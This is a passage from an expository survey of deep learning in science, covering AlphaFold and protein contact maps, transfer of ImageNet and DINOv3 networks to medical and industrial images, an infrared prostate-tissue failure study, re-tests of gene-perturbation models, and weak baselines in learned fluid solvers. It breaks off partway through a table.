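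Researchers recorded the touching pairs in a contact map. For a protein of 300 residues, this is a 300 by 300 table with a 1 wherever two residues lie within 8 ångströms (0.8 billionths of a metre) of each other and a 0 elsewhere. The map looks like a black-and-white picture in which common structures form recognisable patterns. A helix appears as a band beside the diagonal, and two neighbouring strands that run in opposite directions appear as a line perpendicular to the diagonal.

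Deep learning did not improve protein structure prediction at first. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, the early deep networks of the 2010s did no better than MetaPSICOV, a shallow network trained on the output of several coevolution programs. The deep networks made predictions for each pair of residues using only a small window of the protein around that pair.

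Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*, treated a protein's whole contact map as one image. One residual network ran along the sequence. A second combined the first network's output with the coevolution scores in a two-dimensional table and labelled all the residue pairs together, much as an image network labels every pixel of a photograph. Because convolution uses the same filters everywhere, one network could handle proteins of any length. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* found that all the accurate contact predictors that followed used residual networks or variants of them.

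DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which entered CASP13 in 2018, also used a residual network on the two-dimensional table. For each pair of amino acids, it predicted the probability of each of a range of distances rather than just whether the two were in contact, which gave much more information about the shape. A separate calculation then adjusted the chain until it fitted the predicted distances. AlphaFold produced good structures for 24 of the 43 protein segments in the hardest category, against 14 for the next best method. Most other groups then switched from contacts to distances.

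AlphaFold 2 did far better at CASP14 in 2020. The main CASP score, GDT_TS, averages the shares of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. A prediction with 70%, 85%, 95% and 100% of its residues within those distances would score 0.875. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives AlphaFold 2's average as 0.88, with a typical backbone error of about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a carbon–carbon bond.

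CASP also ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction lies above the average entry for the same protein. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports a total of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, or averages of 2.65 and 1.00. The GDT_TS scores matter more because they measure how close a prediction is to the right answer, while the z-scores show only how far AlphaFold 2 was ahead of its rivals.

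AlphaFold 2 kept the table of residue pairs but no longer processed it like an image. The most closely related pixels in a photograph are usually near one another, but related entries in a table of distances are often far apart. If residue 10 is 5 ångströms from residue 80, and residue 80 is 5 ångströms from residue 200, then residues 10 and 200 can be at most 10 ångströms apart, yet the three entries lie in different parts of the table. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates the entry for each pair using the other two sides of the triangles that the pair forms with each other residue. Much of this updating uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, in which the network learns how much weight to give the other entries when it updates each one.

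Two other changes removed steps that researchers had designed separately. The network takes the aligned sequences of related proteins as input, whereas earlier systems relied on coevolution statistics from a separate program. It also predicts the positions of the atoms itself, so training can compare the finished structure with the experimental one and send the error signal back through every stage. The network then refines its prediction by feeding it back in several times. Of the methods from image recognition, it kept the residual shortcut.

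By 2026, single protein chains were the easiest structures to predict. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas, made with the program ESMFold2, that vastly increases the number of known predicted structures. Groups of molecules are harder to predict. CASP17, held in Rome in 2026, had separate rankings for protein complexes, for antibodies bound to their targets, for proteins bound to DNA or RNA, and for predicting how many copies of each protein a complex contains.

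In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, 毛 and 杨 (2026) write that a Chinese team came first in several of these rankings. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side, scores the candidate structures and picks one. The report came from one of the winning institutions and gives ranks but no scores, so it doesn't show how large the remaining errors are.

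Choosing between candidate structures is a separate problem from generating them. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng et al. (2026) asked general-purpose coding agents to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with databases of known sequences and structures and much worse without them, and they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. Even an accurate single structure describes some proteins poorly, because many proteins move between several shapes or have stretches with no fixed shape.

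### Known answers and blind tests

In all three cases researchers had many examples with nearly exact answers. A base caller can train on organisms whose genomes are already known, DeepVariant had the Genome in a Bottle samples, and AlphaFold had the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that structural biologists had been filling for decades. The inexactness matters most for human genomes. A director at Sentieon told Bio-IT World that there is no direct way to measure the truth for an individual sample, so a contest can only compare programs' results with the best available reconstruction.

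Blind contests supplied the most convincing evidence for DeepVariant and AlphaFold. Base calling had no contest like CASP, and Pagès-Gallego and de Ridder write that each new program came with its own data and its own measures, so it was impossible to tell whether a better result came from the network or the training data. Some programs also looked better than they were because their results left out the reads they failed on. When Pagès-Gallego and de Ridder retrained seven published designs on the same human data, one properly decoded only 66% of the test reads, while most decoded more than 90%.

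The borrowed designs also changed as researchers learned more about each problem. Base callers gained an output stage that accounts for the overlap between groups of bases, and AlphaFold 2 replaced convolution with a network that uses the geometry of triangles. DeepVariant changed least, and won a contest with an ordinary image classifier. Biological knowledge was therefore useful even where learning from data had already proved the better approach. This only partly fits Sutton's rule about general methods.

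People retell these three cases because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often borrowed methods work. Even protein structure prediction, the most famous of the three, would have counted as a failure in 2015, when the deep networks still performed worse than a shallow one.

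## Reusing image networks on scientific images

DeepVariant learned from tens of millions of examples, but a hospital or a wildlife survey may have only a few thousand labelled pictures, too few to train a large image network well. Many scientists therefore start from one pretrained on ImageNet.

### Adapting a photograph network

Scientific images first have to be adapted to fit a network built for colour photographs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, used common workarounds. They copied grey X-rays into all three colour channels. For CT scans, which are stacks of X-ray cross-sections, they ran the network on each slice and combined the results. Tissue slides are far too large to process in one pass, so they cut them into squares of 224 by 224 pixels and trained a small extra network to set the weight of each square.

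Once the network has a new final layer for the new labels, the scientist chooses how many of the old weights to change. The options range from freezing them all and training only the new layer to changing them all, which is called full fine-tuning.

There are also methods in between. One changes only the constants that the units add to their totals. Another, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each table of weights W and adds a correction with few free numbers:

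W′ = W + B × A,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 384 by 384, it has 147,456 weights. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the correction has only 24,576. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, found that LoRA with 2.7% of a network's parameters did as well as full fine-tuning, or better, on five sets of colonoscopy pictures.

The early layers of a network trained on photographs respond to edges and simple textures, which occur in almost any picture. If these layers carry over, the new training only has to teach the network how to combine these features, which should take fewer labels. But Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Transfusion* how different the tasks are. An ImageNet photograph usually has one clear subject, while the sign of diabetic eye disease may be a few tiny red dots in a large picture of the retina.

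### Other photographs from the web

Scientists who choose a pretrained network usually assume that a network with higher ImageNet accuracy will also do better on their task. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this with 16 networks on 12 other photograph datasets, including food, birds, flowers and cars. They measured accuracy as log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers, so a gain near 100% counts for more than the same gain near 50%.

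The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99 for frozen networks and 0.96 after fine-tuning. For the same designs trained from scratch, it was 0.55 overall, 0.29 on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, and 0.86 on the larger ones.

The 0.99 correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and the accuracy of its frozen features on other datasets holds only if every network is trained on ImageNet with the same recipe. Kornblith and colleagues found no significant correlation for frozen networks when they used publicly released weights. Some of those networks had been trained with techniques such as dropout, which changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but made the frozen features much less useful on other datasets. Fine-tuning mostly removed this problem.

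Fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 comparisons, but the gain was very small when the task was to tell apart models of car or aircraft. The best network reached 92.7% on cars from scratch and 93.3% with pretraining, and 88.8% and 89.0% on aircraft. Network designs that did better on ImageNet still did better on both tasks, even though the pretrained weights added little. The pictures in these tasks look like ImageNet's, but pretraining on similar pictures is not enough for a large gain if the new task depends on differences that didn't matter in the old one.

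### Retinas and chest X-rays

Raghu and colleagues trained standard ImageNet networks and a family of small, plain convolutional networks on photographs of the retina and on chest X-rays, about 200,000 pictures of each. They scored the networks by AUC, given here as a percentage. The last two columns of the table show the results with only 5,000 retinal pictures.

| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet top-5 accuracy | Retina, from scratch | Retina, pretrained | 5,000 pictures, from scratch | 5,000 pictures, pretrained |
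|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 23.6 | 92.0% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Inception v3 | 22.9 | 93.9% | 96.6% | 96.7% | | |
| Larger plain network | 8.5 | 77.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| Smallest plain network | 1.1 | 73.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% | | |

With the full data, pretraining added at most 0.3 points, and the smallest network came within a point of the ResNet despite being far worse on ImageNet. With 5,000 images, pretraining improved the ResNet by 2.4 points but the plain network by only 0.3. Raghu and colleagues conclude that pretraining mostly made up for a network being too large for the data. That explains most of the gain, though the pretrained ResNet still had the best score on the small set.

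They also compared each layer's outputs before and after fine-tuning, and found meaningful reuse of photograph features only in the lowest two layers or blocks. The lower layers of large networks changed little even when training started from random weights, so a layer's pretrained features are not necessarily useful just because they change little. Part of the benefit of pretraining came from the scale of the weights, since random weights with the same scale also made training much faster.

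In *CheXtransfer* (2021), Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues trained 16 ImageNet designs on the same collection of chest X-rays and reached what they called the opposite conclusion. Pretraining raised AUC by an average of 1.6 points across the 16 designs and helped all but four of them: the 50-layer ResNet, two Inception networks and MNASNet. Smaller networks gained more, and the AUC of the smallest, MobileNetV2, rose from 81.4% to 85.4%.

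The two studies' results agree more closely than their conclusions do. Averaged over the five lung and heart conditions that Raghu and colleagues tested, pretraining lowered the 50-layer ResNet's X-ray score by 0.2 points but raised the scores of the four plain networks by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Both teams found that pretraining did not help the ResNet on X-rays but did help several smaller networks. Pretrained networks also learn faster, so some of the gain that Ke and colleagues measured may be due to their training for only three passes through the data.

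Ke and colleagues found no link between how networks ranked on ImageNet and how they ranked on X-rays. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.08 for networks trained from scratch and 0.06 for pretrained ones. The pretrained networks all scored between 85.3% and 86.6% on X-rays, and the uncertainty on each score was more than a point either way, so there was hardly any ranking to predict. This is still useful to a hospital, because a small network will do about as well as a large one. Cutting the last blocks off four pretrained networks made them about a third of the size on average, with no significant loss in performance.

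The amount of pretraining data also matters. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) pretrained ResNets with 24 to 380 million weights on 1.3 million, 14 million or 300 million photographs. Their smallest network was as large as the largest that Raghu and colleagues had used. Pretraining on 14 million or more photographs helped at every size. The largest network beat an ordinary ImageNet-pretrained ResNet by 1.2 points of AUC on both mammograms and chest X-rays, and by 5.3 points of accuracy on pictures of skin conditions. The large pretrained networks could also match the ordinary one with 30 to 60% of the medical training data. But 14 million photographs did about as well as 300 million, which suggests that adding more would help little.

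### Six datasets collected for a purpose

Kornblith and colleagues had taken all 12 of their test sets from the web, as ImageNet's pictures were. For *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt chose six datasets that experts had collected to solve practical problems. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to designs from 2022, and fitted a line to the scores of those with ImageNet accuracy above 70%. The last column of the table gives the slope of that line multiplied by ten.

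| Dataset | Training pictures | Gain from a network 10 points better on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in cells, under a microscope | 22,582 | 2.9 points |
| Animals caught by camera traps | 14,071 | 1.1 points |
| Melanoma | 46,372 | 0.5 points |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.2 points |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 0.1 points |
| Land use, from satellites | 21,600 | 0.0 points |

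Newer designs brought almost no improvement on four of the six problems. The trend toward better results was much stronger over the full range of networks, including AlexNet. So the early advances of the ImageNet years carried over to these problems, but the later ones mostly did not.

A flat line can also mean that a task is nearly solved. That explains the satellite pictures, on which most of the networks scored above 99%. It does not explain the eye disease set, which came from a Kaggle contest where the winners scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians and Fang and colleagues' best entries scored 0.896. Newer designs did not help on this task, but the researchers had raised their scores by varying the training pictures more, using larger pictures and adding 88,702 eye photographs from an earlier contest. The melanoma result depends on the measure, because accuracy rose more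 clearly with ImageNet accuracy than AUC did.

Fang and colleagues ruled out the numbers of labels and training pictures and the size of the network as reasons why results on the six sets differ from those on the web photographs. The six sets are statistically further from ImageNet than the 12 web sets are, and the researchers suspect that this matters. But within the six, similarity to ImageNet is a poor predictor of the gain. Protein microscopy images, which look nothing like photographs, gained the most, while the cassava leaf images, which are ordinary photographs, gained almost nothing.

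### Networks pretrained without labels

The newest networks for photographs learn without labels, so they can be trained on far more pictures. In the DINO method, a student network learns to give the same output as a teacher network when the two are given different views of one picture. The teacher's weights are a slowly changing average of the student's past weights. Later versions also hide patches of the picture from the student. Meta trained DINOv3 this way on about 1.7 billion images.

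Liu and colleagues tested DINOv3 on a wide range of medical images. They kept its weights frozen and trained only small added layers. The table gives the AUC of the best DINOv3 model they tried on each task.

| Task | DINOv3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 14 conditions on chest X-rays | 0.787 | 0.777, BiomedCLIP, trained on pictures and text from medical articles |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.883, BiomedCLIP |
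| 18 abnormalities on CT scans | 0.798 | 0.731, CT-CLIP, trained on CT scans and reports |
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes, on tissue slides | 0.840 | 0.965, UNI, trained on tissue slides |

DINOv3, an image network that had never trained on medical pictures, did about as well as specialised networks or better on X-rays and CT scans, although one of those specialised networks, CT-CLIP, had only about 50,000 scans to learn from. On tissue slides, DINOv3 did no better than an old ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, which scored 0.842. When tracing nerve cells in electron microscope images, its error rates were about ten times those of older methods. It also failed at outlining tumours in positron emission tomography (PET), which maps where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. Larger versions of DINOv3 were not reliably better, and the middle size did best on CT scans. The networks were frozen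 in these tests, so fine-tuning might have recovered some of the loss.

Liu and colleagues think DINOv3 failed on PET because it detects anatomical structure, while a PET scan shows metabolic activity. In *DINOv2 for PET* (2026), De Maeyer, Brackenier and colleagues tested this idea with three frozen networks of similar design, one trained on 142 million photographs, one on 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, and one on 16,776 PET images.

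The network trained on PET scans outlined tumours better than the networks trained on photographs and on other medical scans in all 30 comparisons. In separating normal from abnormal scans, it led by 0.055 in AUC with a tenth of the labels, but the three networks were level with all the labels. The network trained on other medical scans did no better than the one trained on photographs. De Maeyer and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the difference between images of structure and images of function, rather than the difference between photographs and medical images in general. This is plausible but not settled, because the network trained on other scans was trained on about a hundredth as many images as the photograph network. The tumour test also had only ten patients, and several of the researchers work for a company that develops PET software.

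Rivers seen from space branch much as blood vessels do, so *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (Budimir, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual DINOv3, trained on photographs, with a version trained on 493 million satellite images. It measured how well each frozen network outlined structures in the eye, using the Dice score (twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the sum of their areas). On wide-angle pictures of the retina, the satellite version scored 42.5% for bleeding and the photograph version 37.3%. On one set of ordinary retinal photographs, the two tied at finding vessels. The satellite version had less than a third as many training images, so on some tasks the kind of picture mattered more than the number.

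The results for DINOv3 are less favourable in industrial inspection. In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the same convolutional network, one with ordinary ImageNet weights and one with weights distilled from DINOv3, meaning it was trained to imitate that larger network. The scores run from 0 to 100, but each row uses the usual measure for its task.

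| Pictures | ImageNet, frozen | DINOv3, frozen | ImageNet, fine-tuned | DINOv3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel surfaces | 62.0 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Rubber rings | 73.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Aircraft from above | 72.9 | 70.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| X-rays of metal castings | 21.3 | 7.9 | 29.7 | 27.8 |

After fine-tuning, DINOv3 was the better starting point for every kind of colour picture, but on X-rays of castings the older weights did better whether the networks were fine-tuned or frozen. The gap of 1.9 points after fine-tuning could be chance, since Gharbage and colleagues trained each network once and had only 706 X-rays to train on. The gap between the frozen networks is harder to attribute to chance. DINOv3 did well on chest X-rays, so these results do not mean that it fails on X-rays in general. The results may differ because finding a tiny flaw in a casting is a different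 task from naming a disease, and because the inspection study used a small distilled network.

Tests at other hospitals provide some of the strongest evidence for reusing networks pretrained on photographs. Kutlusan and Li compared a fine-tuned DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, with networks trained from scratch on outlining polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions, using between 479 and 2,075 training pictures of each kind. When the networks were trained on all of these pictures and tested on others from the same source, DINOv2 was no more accurate and missed small lesions more often. But it did better on all eight test sets from elsewhere. These amount to fewer than eight independent confirmations, because one set repeats pictures from another and two of the skin sets come from the same archive as the training pictures. The benefit of pretraining on varied photographs may therefore appear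 only when the scanner or the patients change.

To study what carries over, Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026), in *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, trained networks to generate CT and MRI images, starting either from random weights or from weights that had learned to generate photographs. In networks that worked directly on pixels, the photograph weights brought the statistics of the generated images 21 to 34% closer to those of real scans. Random weights with the same mean and spread did not give the same benefit, so the gain in these networks did not come from the scale of the weights alone. How clearly a network's layers distinguished nearby parts of a picture from distant ones predicted the quality of its images, but how well they separated different diseases did not.

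In that study, weights pretrained on photographs beat weights pretrained on medical scans, the reverse of the PET result. This may be because CT and MRI show anatomy, with edges and shapes like those in photographs. But the evidence on anatomical scans is mixed. *Effective Feature Learning for 3D Medical Registration via Domain-Specialized DINO Pretraining* (2026) reports that a network pretrained on three-dimensional medical scans was better than DINOv2 at aligning one scan with another.

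### Infrared images of prostate tissue

The failures described so far could come from the weights learned from photographs. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) reports one that cannot, because its networks were trained from scratch.

Pathologists usually look for cancer in tissue stained with two dyes, which colour cell nuclei blue or purple and most of the rest pink. An infrared microscope needs no dye because different molecules absorb different infrared frequencies, so each pixel records a chemical measurement. One team imaged 51 slices of prostate from 14 patients at ten infrared frequencies, then stained the same slices and photographed them. They cut both sets of images into 9,639 matching tiles, 31% of which contained tumour, and trained a 50-layer ResNet on each set. They repeated this for 15 random splits of the data, always testing on patients whose tissue was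 not used in training.

| Training images | Accuracy on training tiles | Accuracy on test tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Stained | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Infrared, translated into artificial stained images | 89.5% | 83.2% |

Answering "no tumour" every time would score about 69%. The infrared network scored 76.4%, an improvement only about half as large as the stained-image network's. If it had been tested alone, 76.4% might have seemed a respectable result.

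The last row of the table gives the result of a test of whether the infrared images lacked the necessary information. A second network translated each infrared tile into an imitation of its stained version, and a classifier trained on the imitations almost matched the one trained on real stained tiles. Translation cannot add information about a tile that its infrared image lacks, so the infrared images contained the information and the first network had not used it. Oh and colleagues also tested whether ten channels were too many by compressing them to three, and accuracy fell to between 68.5% and 74.3%.

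They then removed all spatial detail by averaging each tile into ten numbers, and retrained the networks. The network for stained images lost more than 20 points. The infrared network lost less than half a point and gave the same answer as the full version on 84% of the test tiles. It had relied almost entirely on each tile's average chemistry, and its convolutional layers had contributed almost nothing that generalized to new patients.

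Oh and colleagues blame simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest useful cue first. Their explanation runs as follows:

1. The chemical signal is easy to learn because it is present in the raw value of every pixel.
2. That signal alone is enough to classify about 83% of the training tiles and 76% of the test tiles correctly.
3. Tiles that the network already classifies well produce only a small error signal, so training gives it little reason to learn the shapes of cells and glands.
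4. To fit the remaining tiles, it makes small adjustments to the chemical cues, and these do not work on new patients.

In stained images, colour alone predicts tumour poorly, so the network has to learn texture and shape. Two other results fit this explanation. On harder tiles, networks trained on stained images relied more on texture and fine detail, while those trained on infrared images mostly kept to colour. Networks trained on a single infrared frequency also used less fine detail when that frequency was more informative. The explanation concerns which cues a network learns to use when several fit the data, and it does not depend on the network's size or on weights pretrained on photographs.

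Standard remedies helped only a little. Three newer designs, including a transformer, gained 0.9 to 2.5 points over the ResNet, and training methods meant to stop networks from relying on easy cues gained at most 4.0 points. Many of these methods suppress colour, which is often misleading in photographs, but here the "colour" is the chemical signal and is partly a valid cue. A network that combined the infrared images with the artificial stained ones did best, at 84.7%. This approach works only where researchers have paired images to learn the translation from.

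The study covers one tissue, 14 patients and one main design. Its labels may also have favoured the stained images, because experts made them from stained slides. In a separate study of infrared prostate images, which Oh and colleagues discuss, O'Leary and colleagues found that spatial context did improve the results of a network that had a label for every pixel instead of one for each tile. Oh and colleagues think that a network given such detailed labels makes too many errors if it relies on chemistry alone, so it has to learn shapes. If they are right, more detailed labels could prevent the failure, but they have not tested this on their own tiles.

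## Re-tests and audits of published studies

Oh and colleagues found that their infrared network was weak only because they compared it with other models on the same tissue. Many published studies compare a new network only with a weak model, or with none. Other researchers have therefore re-examined these studies, either by running a stronger model on the same task or by checking how the original team tested its network.

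### Thirty-six tasks from leading journals

In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers that presented new deep learning methods in Nature, Science, Cell and their sister journals between January 2024 and September 2026. For each task, they gave the training data to a language model, Claude Opus 5, and asked it to build "a reasonable baseline model". It made five separate attempts, each limited to one script that could run for 30 minutes on four processor cores, without a graphics processor or pretrained weights.

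The tasks use different scores, so the team put them on a common scale:

simple baseline strength = (simple model's score − trivial score) / (deep model's score − trivial score).

The trivial score is what a method gets by always giving the same answer, such as the most common class, or by following a fixed rule. If the trivial score is 0.50, the published deep model scores 0.90 and the simple model scores 0.88, the simple model's strength is 0.38 / 0.40, or 95%. A simple model that only matches the trivial score gets 0%, and one that beats the deep model gets more than 100%.

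The median over the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. On 12 tasks the simple model matched or beat the published one.

A strength of 95% can correspond to very different gaps in error between a simple model and the published network. In predicting the energies of metal clusters, the network had an average error of 41 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom and the trivial predictor 913, so a simple model with an error of 82, twice the network's, would still have a strength of 95%. In predicting how well substances dissolve, the typical errors were 0.95 for the network and 1.10 for the trivial predictor, so a strength of 95% means an error less than 1% larger than the network's. A chemist who needs accurate energies could therefore have good reason to use a deep model that looks barely better on this scale.

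Of the 157 scripts that produced usable predictions, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, so the "simple" models were not always simple. The study therefore gives better support to the claim that a generic model built in half an hour comes close to a specialised one than to the claim that neural networks are unnecessary.

Claude could read the published score in the documentation of at least 23 tasks, although it never had the test answers. In a separate experiment on nine tasks, the team withheld the documentation. The median strength was 88% with the text of the paper and 82% with the data alone. Four of the nine tasks were also among the 36, and three of the four gave similar results with and without the documentation. On the fourth, which predicts finger forces from electrical recordings in muscle, the strength fell from 101% to 15%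 without it. The documentation included an instruction to train a separate model for each person and direction of movement, and losing that instruction probably mattered more than losing the score. When Claude had the test inputs but no training data, the median strength was 17%, which suggests that it was not mostly recalling answers from its own training.

Ellington and colleagues could use only papers with public data, so their results may not hold for the literature as a whole. Twenty-three of the 180 attempts crashed, and counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged.

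The median strength was below 50% on six tasks. All six supply raw sequences, structures or atomic coordinates instead of a table of measured properties, and one would expect learned features to help most with such inputs. But the simple models came close to the published scores on several other tasks with the same kinds of input, and at least one attempt crashed on each of the six weak tasks.

### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off

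Biologists can switch a gene off or turn it up, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. A program that predicted the results could make many experiments unnecessary. Several groups have built foundation models for this purpose, which are large networks pretrained on general data and then adapted to particular tasks. One of them, scGPT, was pretrained on 33 million cells.

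Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. In one experiment, laboratory workers had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other 62 pairs. The simple rival added up the two separate effects:

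prediction for A and B together = value with A + value with B − value in untreated cells.

If a gene's activity is 2.0 in untreated cells, 3.0 with A turned up and 2.5 with B turned up, the rule predicts 3.5 with both turned up. The values are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the effects. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this rule, which uses no data from cells with both genes turned up.

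The additive rule cannot predict interactions, the cases where changing two genes together has an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possibilities. No network was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and when they did they were usually wrong. For most genes, the predictions of three of the models hardly varied across perturbations.

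The harder task is to predict the effect of a gene that nobody has perturbed yet. Here the rivals were the average of all the training perturbations and a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b,

where Y holds the measurements, each row of G describes a measured gene by a few numbers, each row of P does the same for a perturbed gene, W is a small table of fitted weights and b is the average. None of the networks consistently beat either rival. The only approach that consistently beat the rest was the linear model with a P learned from perturbations in another type of cell. Pretraining on perturbations helped, while pretraining on millions of undisturbed cells added little. The tumour-outlining network pretrained on PET scans had a similar advantage over one pretrained on photographs.

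In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, also found a simple method that beat the best deep networks. But researchers soon disputed the choice of score as well.

Some of the differences between a perturbed cell and an untreated one, such as a general stress response, have little to do with which gene was perturbed. Suppose switching off almost any gene raises the activity of the same 200 genes. A model that always predicts this common response will correlate well with the measured change, though it has learned nothing about individual genes. *Systema*, an evaluation framework published in Nature Biotechnology, therefore measures predictions against the average perturbed cell instead of the untreated one. Across ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as the established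 networks. In its workshop slides, EMBL (2025), the European laboratory where Huber works, adopted the point that the common response inflates the usual correlation score.

Miller and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025). They tested whether each of 13 scores could distinguish an uninformative prediction from a nearly ideal one on 14 datasets. Mean squared error often could not. Most genes barely respond to a perturbation, so thousands of unchanged genes outweigh the few that respond, and predicting the average scores well. Deep networks beat the average, the no-change rule and the linear model on scores that gave more weight to the responding genes or compared rankings, and some also beat the additive rule. An earlier paper, *Diversity by Design* (2025), had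 found that training with a weighted error also improved the models.

This reply weakens the claim that the networks had learned nothing, but it does not show that they are accurate enough to replace an experiment, because a network can beat an uninformative baseline without being very accurate. The right score depends on what the biologist wants to know, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, concludes that "the jury is still out".

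The largest positive study is Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, which compared more than 600 models. It shares three authors with the 36-task study. On the single-gene perturbations in the gene-pair dataset, it also found little benefit from foundation models. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 perturbed genes in each of four cell types, some models were clearly better than simple baselines. In one cell type, the best closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the estimated limit set by measurement noise. A network that combined many sources of information reached that limit in two of the four.

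Cole and colleagues gave each gene a list of numbers from some model, then predicted a new gene's effect from the measured effects of the genes with the most similar lists. The ten best lists all came from existing biological knowledge, such as maps of which proteins interact, annotations of gene function and written descriptions of genes. The foundation models trained on cells, DNA and proteins all did worse than the interaction maps, although scGPT and a few others still beat the simple statistical description. More elaborate networks for turning the lists into predictions, including GEARS, which was also in the 2025 re-test, did not beat simply averaging the effects of similar genes. So the paper's title is true if "foundation model" includes a network trained on an interaction map, but the results give less support to the original hope that a network could learn the rules of the cell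 from millions of cells. GenBio AI, the company behind the study, makes some of the tested models, but they did not perform best.

The effects of drugs were harder to predict. No description of a drug molecule convincingly beat the uninformative baselines at predicting the size of each gene's change, though some did at predicting only which genes would rise or fall.

Papers from later in 2026 still disagree on whether deep networks beat simpler models. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports a network that beats random forests and other simple rivals. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports that a trivial linear model beat every deep variant on one of the standard datasets. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that a linear method also beat three well-known networks at predicting effects in cell types missing from the training data.

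*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) gives a likely reason for some of the disagreement. The networks it examines predict well when the true response resembles one in the training data and poorly otherwise, so their scores depend largely on how many such easy cases the test contains. Before running an experiment, a biologist can judge how far to trust a prediction by checking how close the predicted response is to a known one.

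A public contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge, did not settle the matter either. In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, Lapierre, a contestant, says that its scores had substantial problems and that some leading entrants gave their models names such as "Leaderboard Hacker". His own entry, a simple statistical model fitted to averages over cells, came 38th of more than 1,200 and first on correlation.

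### Solving the equations of fluids

Engineers predict the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. A standard program divides space into a grid and calculates the flow in small time steps. Since about 2016 researchers have trained neural networks on the output of such programs, hoping to get the same answers faster.

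McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a standard one on a fluid-related equation. They found 82 papers, 76 of which claimed that the learned solver was better, and checked each of those claims against two rules.

A fair speed comparison between a neural network and a standard numerical program must be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, because the standard program can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. In a two-dimensional flow, halving the number of grid points in each direction leaves a quarter of the points and often allows time steps twice as long, which cuts the computation to about an eighth. If a team compares a less accurate network with a standard program run on a fine grid, part of the measured speedup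 comes from the difference in accuracy. The standard method must also be efficient for the equation being solved, since some methods are orders of magnitude slower than others.

Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the rules, 2 were doubtful, and 14 looked fair. The fair papers tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, which beat the learned solver in seven. The table shows six of the ten.

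| Equation | Citations by July 2023 | Published claim for the network | Against the stronger method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 941 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Transport of a substance by a flow | 911 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 429 | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid | 230 | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
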